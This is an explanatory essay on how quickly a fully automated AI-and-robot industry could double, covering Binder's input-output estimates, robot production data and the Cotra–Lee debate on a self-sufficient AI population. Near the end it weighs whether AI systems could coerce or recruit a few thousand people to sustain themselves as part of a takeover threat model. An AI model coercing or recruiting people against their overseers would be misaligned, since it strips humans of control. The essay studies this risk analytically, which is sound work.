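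Construction delays have a larger effect. In the two-good economy, if each new machine waits six months before starting work, the growth rate falls from 1.43 to 0.91, according to the formula used earlier for delays in building solar farms. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders install materials gradually. Binder's final estimate assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Raising these to six months and two years would lower the central growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46.

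Finally, people will want to consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. In this case, consumption in the model cuts growth roughly in half.

| Factors included (each row adds to the one above) | Doubling time at today's utilisation | At emergency utilisation | Running 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
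| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Poorer ores and costlier energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

In an August 2026 article, Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months if half of output is reinvested, which is close to the result of halving the central rate of 0.788. The supply of goods for people would also double every 20 months. The share reinvested would depend as much on politics as on economics. Binder argues that competition would push it up. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year with full reinvestment, but one reinvested only half its output, the other would have more than twice as much output after two years. This argument applies better to rivals who fear each other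 than to a country that feels safe.

### Older methods and cheaper machines

The central estimate assumes that robots would work exactly as people do now, in factories designed for people. Part 3 of *The AI industrial explosion* drops this assumption but still uses only methods that exist or once existed. It removes offices and other things that only human workers need, as described earlier, and assumes that builders match the fastest construction times on record. It also considers three less certain changes:

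- **Better management.** In a typical manufacturing industry, plants at the 90th percentile make about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close a third of this gap.
- **Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment.** Factories could use flimsier machines, which suit fast growth, as explained earlier.
- **More robots, less machinery.** Robots and computing would cost about 8% of a worker's current wage, so factories could use more labour and less of other equipment.

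The last change would partly reverse American industry's shift since 1947 towards less labour and more equipment. As industry made that shift, the maximum growth rate with free labour more than halved.

To see what older methods could add, Binder compared 97 industries across tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and used a computer to choose the best year's method for each product. Each method requires inputs from the same year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 buildings and 1972 law firms. The exceptions are robots and computers, which always come from the 2017 economy.

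| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, without things that only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with all three further changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | About 6 months |
| Best year's method for the most comparable goods, without things that only people need | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Best year's method for all 97 industries, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

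Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, before consumption. The energy payback calculations start from 1.15 a year, near the bottom of this range. The third row is the best-supported historical figure because Binder could compare those goods in physical units such as tonnes. Binder had to compare other goods in inflation-adjusted dollars, which is less reliable because a machine tool from 1947 is not the same product as one from 2017.

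One reader, an engineer, suggested shortening the doubling time much further by making everything smaller. Most industrial processes finish sooner on smaller pieces, so the reader calculated that an industry built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks and later make full-sized goods. The reader acknowledged that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. Smaller bearings and gears would also need proportionally finer tolerances.

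### A year, then days?

In a 2025 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar starting figure by simpler methods. One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would take about two years to produce the value of those assets. With continuous reinvestment, the same figures give a doubling time of about 17 months. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

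Their other method estimates how quickly a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, at twice the productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But that price is based on spreading the cost of the robot factory over about ten years, and a fast-growing industry would have to build new factories much sooner. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive human designers and managers. They trust this method less than the other, and at one point they loosely put the likely doubling time at "a few years".

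The agreement with Binder's estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two estimates are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting the factory method. The main advantage of Binder's calculation is that it includes the mines, power stations and builders that a growing manufacturing industry would need.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. They estimate that robot numbers would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in robot numbers, the first three would take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. Robot numbers would rise 512-fold in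 just over five years.

They then ask how far this could continue. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots built by 2025. Even if the growth rate rose only tenfold for each 100,000-fold increase in robot numbers, doubling would eventually take less than a week. Their middle estimate is that it would take hours. Since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, they suggest days or weeks as a reasonable limit.

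Binder assumes that a robot uses about a kilowatt, ten times as much as Davidson and Hadshar assume, but that would only lengthen their slowest estimate from six days to nine. A more serious problem is that their calculation extends a trend across nine powers of ten. Past industries cut their costs while a much larger economy supplied them with cheap materials and parts, whereas here the whole supply chain would have to speed up together. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slowly improving type of equipment could hold everything else back. The doubling times of animals, like those of bacteria, are a poor guide to industry. The estimate of a year for the first doubling is much better supported than the estimate of days for a later one.

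### Where Hanson and Shulman fit in

The economist Robin Hanson had already used a simple growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, to study what would happen if machines took over human jobs. He concluded that growth rates could rise tenfold or more. At ten times its present 3% growth rate, the world economy would double in a little over two years, which is slower than Binder's central estimate but close to the estimate that includes consumption. Hanson's model treats equipment mostly as one large total, so it can't be used to identify which industries would hold growth back.

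Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that each doubling of computing power could take less time than the last if AI did the chip research. In the past, he said, each doubling of the number of chip researchers came with about four or five doublings of computing power. With AI doing the research, more computing power would mean more researchers, who would produce still more computing power. Shulman added that growth would be more limited if other necessary inputs failed to keep up.

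Binder's calculation assumes that technology stays the same, so it neither confirms nor refutes Shulman's argument. It does suggest that a fully automated industry could double every year without better technology. For industry to double in weeks or less, AI would have to improve the production of steel, buildings and machine tools as well as chips.

### Could chips be a hidden bottleneck?

Input-output tables can hide a shortage of one essential product. Binder's equipment figures are even less detailed, covering only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder has to assume that a chip factory needs as much equipment per dollar of output as the average electronics manufacturer.

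Suppose chips are 5% of an electronics group's output and require $5 of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, while the group's other products require 50 cents. The average is about 73 cents. That average stays accurate if a growing industry buys the same mix of products, but if chips rose to 40% of the mix, it would be $2.30, about three times as much. Chips would probably be a larger share of the mix in an automated economy, since they make up about half the value of an AI data centre in Binder's model.

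More detailed tables tend to give faster growth. Part 2 of *The AI industrial explosion* uses 71 industries and gets a maximum rate of 0.71 at emergency utilisation, compared with 0.79 for 398 industries. Detail beyond 398 industries might raise the estimate again. However, the comparison cannot rule out a problem with chip factories, because the additional detail is in what industries buy from each other, not in how much equipment they need.

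Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's equipment, even under pessimistic assumptions about cost. If chip factories take longer to build, the industry can start more of them. For example, if a chip factory took 18 months longer than other plants, an economy growing at 0.79 a year would have to start building chip factories for an industry 3.3 times its present size. The economy could manage this if chip factories were a few per cent of all equipment. Binder also admitted not having studied the question in detail and said that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger industry in the tables.

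The reply is convincing on cost. The economy still doubles in 18 months in the test where the computing needed to replace each worker costs ten times as much. The reply is less convincing if extra spending cannot quickly add capacity. A chip company can order three times as many lithography machines, but ASML can deliver them only if its thousands of suppliers also expand. If one of those suppliers could grow by only 30% a year, and nobody found another source or a way to use fewer of its parts, the rest of the economy would eventually have to slow to that pace.

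Other production methods may also stop working at much larger scales. An industry that needed many more high-temperature magnets might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of mixed rare earths to get each tonne of dysprosium. One type of hydrogen-making electrolyser uses about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, and the world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes a year, enough for less than 20 gigawatts. Substitutes exist in both cases. Binder points out that assuming fixed methods also leaves out the savings that usually come with larger production. Both effects are real, but nobody has observed either in an economy that doubles every year. Leontief's successful steel projection covered only five years of ordinary growth.

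### Why many economists expect slow growth

Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the analyses show such rapid growth is possible but reveal "very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, because the likelihood depends mainly on whether full automation happens and whether governments allow it.

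Most economists expect far slower growth. Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that Acemoglu effectively assumes AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level. But even when economists and other experts imagine AI that surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, they typically forecast growth of only about 4% a year.

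*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, gives a more detailed reason for caution. Production needs many different tasks, and the slowest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output however fast the others become. In their data, machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do, but this achieves little if machines keep doing the same tasks. If the tasks that machines performed had not changed since 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, because most of that growth came from machines taking over new tasks.

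Automation has been slow. Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 2% of the remaining tasks have been automated each year. At that rate, half of them would still need people after 34 years. Their model eventually produces explosive growth, but by 2040 AI has raised output by only 4%. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists take these bottlenecks much more seriously than AI researchers do, which explains much of their disagreement.

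Binder replies that a few unautomated tasks would still allow a great deal of growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could rise 20-fold before labour ran short. By then, Binder expects, AI would probably have learned the last task. If people still had to do half the work, however, the same arithmetic would allow output only to double. Moving workers would also take time if the last tasks needed rare skills, such as repairing lithography machines.

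The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. The historical rate of 2% a year comes from machines that engineers designed for one job at a time, whereas a sufficiently general AI could learn many jobs at once. There is already some evidence for this view in software, where researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But a self-copying industry depends much more on physical work, where robots have not yet made similar progress.

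Some of the disagreement is only about what to measure. Economists usually forecast GDP, which counts goods and services by how much people pay for them, while Binder forecasts physical output. Suppose machines, metals and other goods that robots can make account for 10% of spending, and people continue to provide everything else. If the output of those goods rose a hundredfold and they stayed at 10% of spending, GDP would rise by only about 58%. It would rise less if their share shrank as they became cheaper.

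## How long would it take to get there from today's industry?

A fully automated industry might double every year or so, but starting one would first require developing AI that can do the physical work and building the robots for it to control. Industry would then need several years to shift from making consumer goods to making machinery.

### Robots that build robots

The Fujitsu Fanuc plant that Freitas and Zachary described in 1981 has grown into a group of highly automated factories. The company, now called FANUC, uses large numbers of its own robots to assemble new ones (FANUC, 2026). Its machine shops cut robot parts unattended through nights and weekends, and robots do all the assembly and testing of the amplifiers that drive its motors. People still work alongside robot arms to assemble heavy units and machine-tool spindles. They also design, sell and repair the products. FANUC has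 about 10,100 employees and stocks more than 17,000 kinds of repair part, including parts for discontinued models.

Robots can run unattended for longer if they try again after a mistake. When a camera in FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* fails to detect a part, the system repeats the step instead of stopping. Yaskawa, another Japanese manufacturer, has a new plant where AI-controlled robots assemble other AI-controlled robots. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) reports that retries raised the robots' success rate at fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%. For a product with 100 screws, that raises the chance of fastening them all without a failure from 37% to at least 90%.

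Humanoid robots do simpler jobs in the factories that make them. The Chinese company UBTech opened a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026 that can make 10,000 humanoids a year. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTech's own robots unstack, load and carry goods there, working with human operators. The carmaker XPeng started a humanoid production line the same month. XPeng told Xinhua that it had automated more than 80% of the line's core processes, as reported in *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). Most of the industry has relied on semi-manual assembly. XPeng has since moved the start of mass production to January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). XPeng's first robots will mostly greet customers, guide visitors and carry out inspections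 at its own sites.

Most factory work still needs people. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026. Its *Press Releases* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66. Even in South Korea, which has the highest density, employees outnumber robots by more than nine to one.

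Humanoid production is much smaller but growing far faster. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026, which range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The middle count, 22,000, is nearly four times the figure for a year earlier. Different definitions of a humanoid probably explain part of the gap. UBTech says it sold 16,123 humanoids in those six months, but only 921 were full-size.

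### How fast could robot production grow?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated the output of five kinds of robot and how fast it had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
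| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but the differences between types of robot matter more. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach roughly 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this trend unreliable because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. The output of robot arms, which have done useful work for decades, doubles every eight years.

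Demand would change abruptly if robots learned to do most manual work. To estimate how production might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier emergencies. American fighter production was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War raised its growth to 180% a year. American synthetic rubber output grew more than fourfold each year, but the industry took four years to build from almost nothing. After a similar shock, makers of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots might be able to double their output every 10 to 16 months.

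Precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, would run short first. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought them all. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would cut the limit to about 170,000.

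The shortage of reducers should be much easier to fix than a shortage of advanced chips. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres, and they can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are already plentiful enough for a large increase in robot production.

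A new robot plant could open in six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, but usually takes two years or more in the West. Converting a car plant to make robots takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Denain and Rivière expect that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could easily be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. These estimates assume that people still run the factories. Robots that helped build other robots would speed up production, but only after the first few waves were in use.

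### Why the first doubling takes longest

Binder models what would happen to the rest of industry if AI could suddenly do all human work. A simple version starts with a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, while the existing economy also sends it a share *s* of national output every year. Suppose the sector grows at a rate *g* from its own reinvestment and needs *k* dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. It matches the output of the existing economy, doubling the total, after

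*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) years.

The United States puts about 13% of its output into buildings, equipment and other physical capital. With *g* at 0.6 and *k* at 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years if *s* is 13% and 12.5 years if *s* is 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years because the sector soon produces far more equipment for itself than it receives from outside.

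Binder's full model divides the American economy into 71 sectors and keeps consumption at or above today's level. Machinery output doubles within months, because the country makes little of it now compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity output is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand, so it takes about four years to double. The next doubling takes about two years, since by then the economy has nearly reached the mix of industries that grows fastest. Demolishing surplus shops and offices to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

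At first, the boom could make goods more expensive and bring more people into factories. Investors would compete for the same machine tools and builders, and idle plants would reopen. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, which roughly matches Denain and Rivière's more optimistic figures.

Four years is therefore a reasonable estimate for the first doubling, counted from when AI can do all the work. Binder expects the spread of the technology to add a few years at worst, a small delay compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive, which Binder illustrates with the dates 2030 and 2050.

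### The last task in twenty

Some jobs may take much longer to automate than others. Binder argues that output could still grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in 20, but this assumes that workers who move over from other tasks can do the remaining work as efficiently as the people who do it now.

Output can grow less if the tasks that still need people are scattered. Someone who clears jams in one large factory can stay busy all day, walking from machine to machine. If the same amount of work is spread over remote mines and telephone poles, that person may spend three-quarters of the day travelling or waiting. If people still had to do 5% of today's work, it would then take up 20% of today's working hours, and output could grow only fivefold.

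People with specialised skills can be scarce even when workers are plentiful overall. Suppose 10,000 people can repair a certain kind of chip-making machine, and each can train one more person every two years. The number of repairers can then double only every two years, however many people from other fields want the job. Growth in chip production would have to slow to that pace unless the machines became more reliable or AI learned to repair them.

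AI could reduce both problems before it solved them. With a camera and an earpiece, it could guide an untrained worker through a repair, so the economy would need fewer experts. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and one operator could similarly control robots at many sites. Remote control helps when the AI lacks judgement, but not when the robot's hands are too clumsy.

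Binder's argument for fast growth is convincing, but it does not show that industry could run without people. An economy that had grown 20-fold with people doing one task in 20 would still stop if those people disappeared.

### Ten years or fifty?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone. Cotra defines this as a set of AI systems, along with their chips, power supply, robots and factories, that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to maintain their power stations and data centres and, to expand, mine quartz and make new chips. Eventually they would have to invent replacements for resources that ran out. Being able to do this work would not be enough, since people might still be running the power stations when they died.

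At the start of 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Most of this gap comes from disagreement about when anyone will build a good enough robot, rather than how long mass production would take. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all of a person's physical abilities to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired ones. It could happen sooner on Denain and Rivière's figures. If output reached 5 to 10 million a year three years after demand took off, and then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million in six or seven years. But even Lee's slower estimate accounts for only 10 to 20 of his 50 years.

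Cotra's date is also tight. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robots. To have 10 million by early 2036 on the same schedule, demand would have to take off by about 2032, and there would still be almost no time to install the robots and find out what they could not do.

### Hands, repairs and know-how

Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, a task that is harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their control software, as it was with self-driving cars. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook, which is worse than today's robot hands. Lee partly concedes the point, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs.

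A recent test by the American company Figure supports Cotra. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The hands were presumably the same, so better training made most of the difference. But a robot that fails 44% of the time is far from replacing a worker, and handling machine parts leaves less room for error than folding towels.

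Lee's second objection is durability. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. As shown earlier, growth could still be fast despite frequent breakdowns if robots repaired one another. Breakdowns matter much more if people have to do the repairs or if every broken robot has to go back to its factory.

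Lee also argues from experience. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin profits held them back. Self-driving cars were slow to improve from handling 99% of situations to 99.99%, and nobody could predict how long that would take. These are good reasons to expect delays, though both examples come from a period when AI was much less capable.

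Cotra expects stronger incentives in the AI industry. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by no more than a couple of years once the technology worked, partly because AI companies could take over slow suppliers. Her argument is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power stations, which usually need permits.

The two also disagree about whether automating chip factories would be profitable. Cotra's answer to the problem of tacit (unwritten) knowledge, described earlier, assumes that companies will profit from training AI on what their workers know. Lee questions this because he thinks chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to fix the machines, so replacing them might save only their wages. Cotra replies that demand for AI chips is growing faster than the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is adding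 capacity. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that new American factories lack trained staff. If a shortage of skilled people limits the number of factories, automating their work is worth far more than their salaries.

Collier also asked about the thousands of less profitable products further up the supply chain, whose production no company has much reason to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make them, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

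Cotra also sees a route without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to make microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some such method, but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built anything like this, and progress with artificial cells has been slow, so the timing of this route is even harder to estimate.

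### How many people would the machines still need?

An AI population could become nearly self-sufficient long before it could do without people entirely. Cotra thinks a few thousand people, working alongside millions of robots and following an AI's instructions, might be enough to support it. Lee agrees that AI could direct human workers this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be there to do the 1% of the work that its robots can't.

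Both numbers could be right, for different industries. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time workers, allowing for holidays. The compact industry in the earlier example, with 1,000 large plants, would need 5,000 people with one on duty at each plant, or 50,000 with ten. An industry with a million scattered mines, substations and workshops would need 5 million, even with one on duty at each. An AI population that took over the world's existing industry would not have to build a new supply chain, but it would inherit all of those sites.

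Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee expects them to need about that many even after much more automation. Cotra would like researchers to map who does what in the mines, power stations and factories behind AI, and to track how the total changes. The number matters for the risk of an AI takeover because AI systems could not easily coerce or recruit tens of millions of people, but might manage a few thousand.

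### What would change their minds?

Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids companies make, and how much of the work of producing AI shifts from people to machines of any kind. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years, she would lengthen her forecast for the humanoid route.

Lee would especially watch the number, abilities, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and hiring people for the rest. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if they were not very good.

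By that test, a nearly fourfold rise in shipments in a year is evidence against Lee's forecast, but weak evidence, because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity and total shipments are still tiny compared with the number of human workers. Repeat orders from factories that had used humanoids for at least a year would be more informative, especially if the buyers published how often the robots broke down and who repaired them.
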